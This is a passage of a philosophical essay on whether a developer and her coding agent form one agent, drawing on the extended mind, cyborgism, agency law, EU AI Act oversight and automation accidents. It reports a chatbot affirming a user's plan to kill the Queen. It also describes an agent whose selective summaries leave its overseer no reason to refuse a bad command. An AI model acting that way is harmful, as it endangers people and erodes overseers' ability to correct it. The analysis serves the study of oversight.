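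A defender of the extended mind can point out that Clark requires only "more-or-less" automatic endorsement, and that people sometimes double-check their own memories too. A developer might learn over several months that the agent always lists tables correctly, and trust its lists while still reading every deletion command closely. The lists, but not the deletion commands, would then be a reasonable candidate for part of her memory. This reply is fair and will cover more cases as models become more reliable. But the condition concerns whether a person trusts the resource, so it can be met even when that trust is mistaken. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open.

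Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a case where misplaced trust in an AI had grave consequences. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks discussing with a chatbot companion his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he told the chatbot that he was a trained assassin, it agreed and assured him that the plan could work. He then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler treats this as a "distributed delusion", sustained by both the person and the AI. A chatbot can preserve a false belief as a notebook does, but it can also agree with the belief and add to it, much as a friend might.

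Osler also argues that a tool can be part of someone's thinking to different degrees, rather than simply being part of it or not. The degree depends on several dimensions, including how much the person trusts the tool, how easily they can reach it and how closely it fits them personally. An AI can score highly on these and still make its user's thinking worse.

Suppose that halfway through the move the developer asks the agent which tables remain and acts on the answer at once. If she does this habitually, the agent's record is working as her memory, and an error in it gives her a false belief of her own. If she first checks the answer by querying the new server, she is using the record as a source. Similarly, the more readily she approves what the agent proposes, the better the agent meets the condition of automatic endorsement, and the less protection her approval gives. A vendor therefore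 can't credibly describe the agent as an extension of her mind in this sense and also present her approval as an independent safeguard.

The notebook is also a poor model for a coding agent because it doesn't act. Otto reads the address in it and walks to the museum himself, whereas a coding agent also acts on the information it finds. It might rename a column that the developer has never heard of, and it would be odd to say that she intended the change just because it was made under her account. The conditions for extended belief don't help determine whose action it was.

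### AI extenders and midtended cognition

One alternative is to drop the requirement of automatic endorsement. Margondai and colleagues favour "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. An AI extender can extend a person who remains critical of it. Unlike a notebook, it has abilities of its own and adapts to its user, so the person's own ability may weaken, they may come to depend on the extender, or someone may manipulate them through it.

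On this approach, the important questions are what the person and the AI achieve together and what the person can do without the AI. Clark and Chalmers treated a drop in performance after a tool was removed as a sign that it had been part of the system. The worry about AI extenders is that people may end up less capable without the AI than they were before they had it. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Reviews of classroom studies, by contrast, found that calculators improved students' skills. Margondai and colleagues reasonably regard the effect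 of generative AI on skills as an open question. For the shop, it matters whether the developer could still finish the move by hand if the agent failed halfway through.

The notebook and the AI extender both seem to help carry out an intention the person already has. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that generative AI can also help to form the intention itself. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word they wanted. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague helped to form the sentence.

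Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the AI version of this "midtended" cognition, because it lies between an intention formed within the person and a process that extends outside them. It occurs when an AI system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. They describe it as the meeting of two loops, one in which the person writes, reads and revises, and one in which the model generates text and takes its own output as new input. It counts as midtended only if the person adopts what the model generates as part of their own creative work. A potter's idea for a bowl develops as the potter handles the clay, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo write that generative AI is like clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

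Midtended cognition requires the person and the AI to interact within a sentence or a drawing, so much ordinary use of AI doesn't qualify. Someone who enters a prompt and waits for a finished picture is having a conversation, as they would with a designer. The developer is also in conversation with her coding agent when she asks for a script and gets one back. If she writes the script herself while her editor completes each line, the work is midtended, and her plan for the move may change with the completions she accepts. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use "depth" for how fine the exchange is and "width" for how much context the AI responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written.

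Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo still regard the human as the only true agent. In their view, the human purposes in the training data shape a model's output, but the model has no purposes of its own. Yet on their account it is harder to tell whose purpose has prevailed. A person may accept a suggestion because it is what they would have said, or from laziness, or because they fear their own attempt would be worse. In another of their examples, a diner is hesitating over the wine list when a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of a wine whose producer has paid for the promotion. The diner may feel that the choice was their own, so a sense of authorship is weak evidence that the person decided the outcome.

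### Cyborgism and the base model

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus (2023) cared more about whose preferences direct the work than about whether a person feels like the author. They wrote for AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of this research to AI assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus feared that making models into better assistants would also bring dangerous autonomous agents closer. They proposed that researchers instead use base models and supply the direction these models lack.

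A base model has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Kees and janus understand it in terms of simulator theory, and they compare thinking to a journey through a landscape. An agent's preferences nudge the journey at critical points, and these small nudges add up, so the agent tends to return to its aim after a disturbance. A base model has no such aim. It continues whatever text it receives, and a slight change of wording can lead somewhere completely different.

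The argument rests on how base models are trained. The model learns to predict the next token of a text that already exists, so training never rewards a worse prediction for leading the text somewhere else. Kees and janus argue that the model still only predicts, and doesn't steer, when people use it to generate new text. They say it may do some computation for later tokens while predicting the current one, but they see this as a way to predict well, not as a preference about where the text should go.

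This makes a base model a poor assistant. It loses track of the topic, treats its own mistakes as a sign that more should follow, and has no information about the date unless the prompt includes it. Kees and janus want the human to compensate by keeping the aim in mind and noticing when the text has drifted. In return, the human gets varied ideas from a model that will work from any premise and can start afresh at any moment. It doesn't matter that most of the output is bad if the human can pick out the best.

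Janus built an interface for this called Loom, which displays text as a branching tree. The user generates several continuations of a passage, chooses one and continues from there. They can also return to an earlier point to try another branch, and prune unproductive ones. Janus usually generated a handful of continuations but sometimes a hundred or more, and normally branched again within a paragraph. Janus wrote little by hand, often only a word or half a sentence. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

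A rough calculation shows how much direction this kind of choosing can give. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two. Forty choices among eight continuations therefore carry

40 × log₂ 8 = 120 bits.

Forty decisions to approve or refuse a command carry at most 40 bits of information, and only about 7 if the developer refuses one command in forty. These numbers show that someone using Loom can direct the details of a text much more closely than someone who only approves or refuses what an agent proposes. They don't measure how important each decision is, since one refusal could save a day's orders.

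### The only one steering

Kees and janus describe a cyborg as a combination of human and artificial thought directed by human preferences alone. The human is in control because "the human is the only one steering". They add in a footnote that the human and the AI together function as an agent, although the AI by itself does not. By treating the pair as a hybrid agent, they go further than Clark and Chalmers, for whom the agent is still Otto.

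Kees and janus contrast the cyborg with a "genie", an AI that carries out an order and then waits for the next one. Even an obedient genie fails the test, because it chooses how to get from the order to the result. They argue that someone who builds a system to do the kinds of things an agent does has probably built an agent, even if it can't act without permission. They use missile design as an analogy. A better shape makes a missile more accurate and leaves the aiming to the person who fires it, while a computer that corrects its course makes it more accurate still but takes over some of the aiming. Many improvements are of the second kind, so designers will keep being tempted to give up a little more control.

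Kees and janus therefore warn of a "significant risk" that people will build human-in-the-loop systems in which the human is not the source of agency. They attribute the risk partly to the lack of a formal account of agency, which leaves researchers to rely on their own judgement. One rough check would be to give the same model to users with different goals, and then to give the same user different models. If the human alone is steering, the outcome should depend much more on the user's goals than on the model.

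Several people who commented on the proposal doubted that only the human steers. One thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Someone who replied accepted that the proposal depended on answering this. Another commenter thought the steering claim contained an important truth but was false without qualification, because the model's contributions also affect the direction and the characters it generates sometimes appear to pursue goals. Someone else expected that if things went wrong, the human and AI together would develop goals that neither had before.

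Janus's account of how Loom came about gives some support to these doubts. Janus had been writing stories with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and already wanted an interface that could save branches. In one story, a character began to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove possible histories together. Janus got another character to ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual. Janus thinks this happened because repeated selection had brought the story into line with janus's thoughts. But janus had not chosen or expected a manual, and found the nature of the control "mysterious". The model determined much of what janus could select from.

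The evidence that cyborgism works is also thin, and Kees and janus describe much of it as anecdotal. Janus reported that GPT-3 had not been a great direct help with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of language models. Commenters raised a further limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If the model does a fraction p of the work instantly and the human has to do the rest, the work can speed up by a factor of at most

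S = 1 / (1 − p).

If a model does 90 per cent of the work and a human does the rest, the work can get at most ten times faster. An agent that doesn't wait for a human to choose each paragraph doesn't have this limit. This is one reason to expect any "cyborg period", in which the pair does better than the AI alone, to end.

### What agent training did to the premise

The claim that the model has no preferences of its own no longer fits the leading models. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, but they then train it on human judgements of its answers and on success at tasks. Kees and janus had already observed that training on human judgements makes models more goal-directed. They wanted alignment researchers to avoid relying on it, but AI companies went on to make agents their main products. One such agent, the coding agent in the database job, makes a plan, tries another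 command after an error and keeps going until the tables have moved, showing the persistence that Kees and janus had wanted the human to supply.

Simulator theory doesn't restore the premise. Even if all the goals belong to the Assistant character rather than the network, they still affect what happens, so the user isn't the only one directing the outcome. A defender could answer that the Assistant's goal is simply to do what the user wants, but an Assistant with that goal would still be a genie. Kees and janus accept that an AI's preferences cause no immediate problem while they agree with the human's, but object that people usually can't see what those preferences are.

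Cyborgism is still possible with a base model. The developer could write the first lines of a script for moving the database, generate eight continuations, correct the best one, and branch again from there. She would run the finished script herself. This would take much longer and might not be safer, because a base model tends to continue a careless script carelessly. But she would have chosen or written every part of the script, and she alone would have the aim of keeping the orders safe.

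With the coding agent, she sets the goal, but the agent makes many of the choices that determine the outcome. It chooses the order of the tables, what to do about a record that won't copy and when to report success. Asking it for three plans and picking one is a little like using Loom, except that a base model samples its continuations without selecting them by any preference, while the agent may already have rejected a slow plan that would have kept the accountant's monthly report working. If she thinks of that plan herself and asks for it, she does more of the steering, but the agent still does some.

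## The view that human and AI are separate agents who cooperate

If the coding agent makes some of the choices that determine the outcome of the database move, the simplest description may be that there are two agents. The developer has goals, the software has a task, and they cooperate while each making their own decisions. People already think of clients and lawyers this way, and European law takes a similar approach to the people who oversee AI systems. On this view, the developer may have to answer for much of what the software does, but neither is part of the other.

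### Agency under supervision

Two car crashes raised the question of who is responsible for an automated system's actions before coding agents did. In February 2016, one of Google's automated cars ran into a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Three months later, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) used these cases to ask what kind of agent such a machine is and which people are responsible for what it does.

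Many ethicists feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow argued that the programmers of an autonomous weapon can't fully predict what it will do, that an officer's orders don't fully determine it, and that punishing the weapon makes no sense. Nyholm answers that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. A gap arises only if the machine acts independently of people, and Nyholm denies that current cars and weapons do.

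The argument depends on distinguishing several kinds of agency, each within a limited domain. A system has basic agency if it pursues goals based on representations of its surroundings, and principled agency if it also follows rules. Its agency is "supervised and deferential" if an authority also watches over it and can stop it or take control. To have responsible agency, an agent must be able to understand criticism and defend or change its conduct in light of principles. An automated car heads for a destination, obeys traffic law and defers to its driver or maker, so it has supervised agency. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it does, so Nyholm didn't attribute responsible agency to it.

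The coding agent has supervised agency too, as long as it keeps to its permissions and the developer can stop it. Unlike the car, it can also give reasons when she asks why it wants to drop a column, and then defend the plan or change it. Because Nyholm defines agency by what a system can do, it's no longer obvious that such software falls short of responsible agency. It still can't take responsibility as a person can, for example by compensating the shop for lost orders, so the developer can't shift the blame to it just because it argues well.

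Nyholm argues that a supervised party acts alone or together with its supervisor depending on who started the activity and whose goal it serves. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure the job is done properly, they are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. The coding agent resembles the child with the rake, because moving the database was the developer's goal.

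An agent who supervises can be responsible even when another agent does most of the work. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank, with the child holding the gun and the adult supervising. The adult is responsible, because the adult started the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent of the two. Similarly, a driver who supervises an automated car and would take over if necessary is responsible for how it drives. But if the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it as the manufacturer sees fit, the manufacturer's engineers bear much of the responsibility. To decide who is responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands broadly how it works.

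In the database job, the answers to these questions are different people. The developer started the agent, can stop it and sees its commands. The company that trained the model knows more about how it generally behaves, and gave it many of the habits it relies on when her instructions don't cover a situation. Nyholm describes a car owner as setting the goal and the manufacturer as determining the means, and doesn't try to settle how they should share responsibility. Responsibility is even harder to divide for a coding agent, because the developer determines some of the means whenever she refuses a command.

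Nyholm applies this account only to machines that people can control, or at least stop or update. He accepts that a machine beyond human control could leave a real responsibility gap. So describing the developer and the agent as collaborators can't show that she controls it, because the description applies only if she does.

### Whether supervision amounts to acting together

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that machines can have supervised agency but denies that this is enough for acting together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side, for example, aren't going for a walk together. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two agents do something together only if each intends that *they* do it. Each must also intend that they do it because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. Scott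 Shapiro extends the account to hierarchies, where the subordinate intends to fit its plans to the authority's orders.

An automated car can do its job without meeting these conditions, because it only has to aim for the destination while the passenger aims to use the car to get home. Other theories of joint action fit Nyholm's view even less well. Margaret Gilbert's theory requires the parties to take on obligations to each other, which Köhler thinks only morally responsible agents can do. John Searle's theory treats the intention that "we" do something as a biological phenomenon.

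Köhler proposes instead that people use such machines as instruments, and that an instrument can itself be an agent. The police use dogs this way. A trainer has to prepare the dog for its job, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler of the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders, and is responsible for foreseeable harm if the risk was too high. Köhler thinks similar but stricter rules apply to the designers of AI systems, because they have much more control over their product than a trainer has over a dog.

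The developer and the software are two agents on either account, but which account fits depends on how she works. If she types a request and then approves each command, the software aims to move the database and she uses it to get that done, much as Köhler describes. If she edits the agent's plan and keeps the final switch for herself, and the agent rearranges its remaining steps around hers, then their plans fit together and the transcript shows both plans. This is much closer to acting together than anything the car did, though it remains doubtful whether the software intends that the two of them move the database together. Köhler takes no position on whether anyone could build an AI system with such an intention.

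### The client and the lawyer

The law of agency has a well-developed model of how one agent acts for another. A principal and an agent (called a "delegate" below to avoid confusion) agree that the delegate will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this means the delegate must act only for the principal's benefit.

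A client doesn't become part of her lawyer, however closely they work together. The lawyer's signature can bind the client only because the law gives one person's act an effect on another. The duty of loyalty presupposes two people. It's needed because lawyers have their own interests, such as charging more or finishing early, and know things their clients don't. Agency law also protects outsiders, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that the outcome for them often depends on what they know about the relationship. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a principal may have to answer for an act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the delegate was authorized to do it.

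The problems of delegation carry over fairly directly to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask permission and whether it may pass work to other agents. The developer likewise didn't say whether her agent may delete the old database, and once the job is under way, the agent will have information about the tables that she lacks.

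The usual remedies work less well on AI agents. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work because these agents' decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. A client can sue a dishonest lawyer or withhold the fee, but neither threat has much effect on software. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that software also does not agree to be under the principal's control. But its developer can halt, edit and copy it.

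Halting the agent is easier than recalling a lawyer mid-negotiation. But halting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and stopping the move halfway may leave the shop with two incomplete databases.

The developer can also edit the agent by rewriting its instructions, or by removing a misleading exchange from the text so that it continues as if the exchange had never happened. No client can do this to a lawyer, and a sensible client might not want to, because part of a lawyer's value is that they may refuse a bad instruction. The company that made the model can change it more deeply through further training, without asking the developer. The agent therefore follows the company's rules as well as the developer's. Lawyers likewise owe duties to the court, but the company's rules, unlike those duties, can change with each new release of the model.

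The developer can easily get second opinions by giving the same problem to ten copies of the agent and comparing their plans. The copies probably share many blind spots, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten lawyers. Copying also makes dismissal less effective, because if the developer stops one copy and starts another, the new one would make the same mistake.

Despite these differences, a person who delegates to an AI agent still sets a task for another party whose aims can diverge from their own, and outsiders still need to know what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a technical framework that would let outsiders establish when and under what conditions a person has authorised an AI agent to act. But consent, legal duties and the fear of losing a livelihood do much to keep human delegates loyal, and software has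 none of these. Calling a coding agent a delegate therefore describes how the work is divided but gives no reason to trust the agent as one would trust a lawyer.

### When two agents form a third

Separate agents can sometimes make up a further agent. People say that a company wants to enter a market, and Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some statements of this kind are literally true. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that specify how it would like things to be, and be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is good evidence that it meets these conditions.

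Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals to them, but nobody explains anything by attributing a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. Deliberate cooperation doesn't make a group an agent either. Striking workers act together, but List says that the agents are still the individual workers. The developer and her software could therefore collaborate as fully as Nyholm supposes without forming a third agent.

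A group can also reach conclusions that none of its members accept. Suppose the developer and the coding agent agree to delete the old database if the agent judges that every order is on the new server and the developer judges that no report still needs the old database. Their opinions might be as follows.

| | Every order is on the new server | No report needs the old database | Deletion is safe |
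|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | No | No |
| The pair, under its rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither party thinks the deletion is safe, but it goes ahead under the rule because each party's doubt concerns a question that the other decides. Blomberg thought real group agency might require conclusions like this one, which no member holds, but they are also a risk for anyone who designs such rules.

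One such conclusion doesn't make the pair an agent. The pair would need lasting beliefs and goals that guide what both parties do and that we need to explain their behaviour. A short session rarely provides these. The goal comes from the developer, the working record may last no longer than the conversation, and once the tables have moved the pair has nothing left to pursue. We can explain the whole job by what she asked for, what the software did and what she approved.

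A longer arrangement might qualify as a hybrid agent. Suppose that for two years the shop handled every change to its data under a written policy that developers and AI agents both revised, and that both consulted a log of past decisions. If the policy continued to guide decisions after the developer left and the shop replaced the model, no single participant's aims would explain those decisions. But the agent would then look more like a department of the shop than like one developer with her software. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. They add that, for now, AI systems get most of their goals from the people who operate them.

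List describes a difference between groups and AI systems that supports treating the user and the AI as separate agents. A group agent is made up of people and can't act unless some of them do, whereas people typically design and start an AI system, which can then run with little or no help. List compares those people to an adult's parents, who helped to make the person but are not part of them. This description fits an agent that works overnight while the developer using it sleeps, but it fits less well if the agent needs her approval for every command, because then it can't act unless she does. List sets aside hybrid systems such as drones with remote pilots, which this arrangement somewhat resembles.

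David Storrs-Fox took up the separate question of whether anyone could blame such a pair in a July 2025 talk at the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). For AI systems in general, List holds people responsible only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly operating the system, authorising its use or designing it. Their combined responsibility may be less than the harm seems to warrant. List therefore suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability.

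Recent proposals for closer teamwork also tend to keep the roles distinct. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to be active teammates, but ask designers to specify whether the relationship between people and agents is one of supervision, delegation, cooperation or coordination. They also argue that human involvement makes accountability clearer, because the operator or supervisor can often be identified as responsible. However, identifying someone as responsible doesn't give them any more power to prevent errors.

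A 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* uses the term "co-agency" for action distributed among people, AI systems and institutions. *Behind the Paper*, which explains the article's purpose, recommends examining such an arrangement by asking who takes the initiative, how far the AI's decisions extend, how people supervise it and who is responsible. The worry is that accountability can weaken when roles are unclear, even if people remain involved.

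### The overseer in European law

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this worry. For uses of AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the organisation that uses it, or both.

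Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people who have the job of overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output
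- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the human overseer must be able to understand, doubt, override and stop the AI system. This makes sense only if the overseer can reach a judgement that differs from the system's output. The Act therefore treats the overseer as separate from the system whose risks they are supposed to reduce, although Article 14 takes no position on whether an AI system is an agent.

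Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk uses, Article 14 doesn't require two people to check the output separately, and it doesn't expressly require the overseer to have any source of information besides the system.

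None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

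The delay was partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management.

The database job would probably fall outside Article 14 even after these dates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and biometrics, and moving a shop's customer records doesn't obviously fit any of them. If the shop used AI to sort job applications, that would be a kind of use the page lists.

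### Separation on paper and in practice

An organisation can appoint an overseer without getting an independent judgement. When the developer decides whether to approve a deletion, she relies on what the agent tells her about the orders, and the agent has chosen which tables to inspect and which problems to mention. If its summary leaves out the day's orders, she can still refuse, but the summary gives her no reason to. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal commentary, similarly questions whether a human's mere presence in automated decisions implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

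Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to solve this by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it would be to enforce the awareness requirement, and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The developer may understand automation bias and still approve the deletion because the log is long, the shop has to reopen in ten minutes and the agent has been right all day.

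Defenders of the separate overseer reply that these are reasons to enforce the separation, not to drop it. If an auditor becomes too close to a company's managers, the usual response is to change the auditor or tighten the rules, rather than conclude that the auditor was always part of the management. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), takes this approach to AI. It considers many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic, but proposes practical measures to make oversight effective. Its later checklist, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, holds that an overseer must have access to all the information relevant to the decision, and warns that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

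In the database job, the developer could count the orders on both servers with her own query. A colleague who hadn't written the request could review the deletion, and the scaffold could block it until both checks were complete. She and her colleague would then have evidence besides what the agent had selected for them. The shop would lose some of the speed it wanted from an agent, which is one reason such measures tend to lapse.

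This reply is good advice about how overseers ought to work, but it doesn't show that a particular overseer is independent. A vendor who names an approver has shown only who has the job.

The objection doesn't show that the developer and the software are one agent. A client who signs whatever her lawyer puts in front of her is still a separate person, though she trusts the lawyer too much. Likewise, the developer can have her own goals and the power to stop the software without being any check on it. If a vendor says that her approval makes the job safer, the claim should be judged by whether she notices bad commands and refuses them. The fact that she is a separate agent doesn't show that she does.

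## The view that the human serves as a part of the machine

A developer who can refuse a bad command but can't recognise one provides little real supervision. Some engineers and critics of automation argue more broadly that in many arrangements the machine directs the work and the person does what it can't, such as fetching things or taking the blame when it fails. If they are right, a person can be part of a hybrid agent without being in charge of it.

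### Woods's computer consultant

Woods, who wanted engineers to judge a human and a machine as one joint system, described such an arrangement in 1985 using an imagined computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the program selects the information it needs, asks for it, and then offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer, and then either acts on the solution or overrides it. Woods left readers to judge how typical this was, but noted that engineers had already built expert systems this way.

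A program that can't examine a patient or turn a valve needs someone to collect its data and carry out its decisions. Designers typically left these jobs to the user. Woods observed that the design problem then became "how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The user also filters out bad answers, while the program controls the exchange.

Designers who think this way tend to see a user who rejects the program's answers as the problem. Woods cites a 1983 suggestion that a medical program should let physicians enter the facts they consider important, even if the program ignores them. The physicians might still feel consulted. Woods also reports that some developers of diagnostic systems saw little point in good explanations, because they feared users who learned from them would leave and compete with the company.

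The work left to the user can be the hardest part of the job. Woods quotes a 1984 account of software for designing computer chips, which did the whole layout without the engineer. When it left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to connect them without knowing why the program had put everything else where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning. A developer is in much the same position when a coding agent gets stuck after 300 steps and leaves her with the half-moved database.

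### Responsibility without authority

The user of a machine consultant is responsible for the outcome and can in principle override any solution. Woods doubted that users really have this authority, because in practice they can only accept or reject a finished answer. He warned of a double bind in which users don't judge the answers. Some will reject everything, perhaps by finding reasons to call the machine unreliable, and others will accept everything, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind, because the specialist takes on both authority and responsibility.

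The bind can affect even a careful person, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that approving a bad command costs the developer an amount *a* in blame and trouble, and that refusing a good one costs her *r*. If she thinks a command is bad with probability *p*, refusing it is better for her only if

p × a > (1 − p) × r, which means p > r / (a + r).

If a mistaken refusal and a mistaken approval are equally bad for her, she should refuse any command that is more likely to be bad than good. But her manager may notice every delay she causes and blame the software for most bad commands. If a mistaken refusal is nine times as bad for her as a mistaken approval, she does best to refuse only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that a command is bad. The shop could lose a day's orders to a bad command, so it might prefer her to refuse when the chance of one is only 5 per cent. She still has the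 authority to refuse, but her employer has given her reasons not to use it.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the human in it can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

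Elish gives the example of the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so operators inferred the level from a tank that stayed full throughout. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

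Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots, who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

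Elish attributes part of this pattern to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part that can officially have failed.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technician could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly immediately after well-publicised accidents. The argument is mainly about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few chosen accidents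 can't show how common the pattern is.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Elish points out that news coverage soon began to treat Vasquez as the cause, and that the local police chief told a reporter Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

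| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph under software control | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
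| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the driver | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her previous locations each time her classification changed, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although it trained its drivers to expect them.

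Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no alert when the delay began. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software would slow the car only gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

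The design therefore relied on Vasquez to do the emergency braking. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Two people had shared these jobs until the autumn of 2017, when Uber cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When Uber examined some between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones.

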